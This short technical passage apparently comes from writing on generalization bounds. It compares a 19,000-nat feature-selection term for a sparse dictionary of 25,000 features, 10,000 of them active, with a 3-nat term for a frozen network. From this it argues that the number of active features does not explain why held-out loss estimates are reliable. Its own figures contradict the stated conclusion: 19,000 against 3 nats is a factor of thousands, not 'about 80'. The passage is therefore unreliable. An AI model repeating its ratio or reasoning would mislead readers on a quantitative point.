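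With 10,000 active features out of a dictionary of 25,000, the feature-selection term is about 19,000 nats. It accounts for choosing the features after seeing the held-out text. The corresponding term for a frozen network is 3 nats at δ = 0.05, so the plain bound is about 80 times smaller. The held-out estimate of a frozen network's loss would be equally accurate if the network used every feature in the dictionary, so the number of active features cannot be the reason the estimate is reliable.
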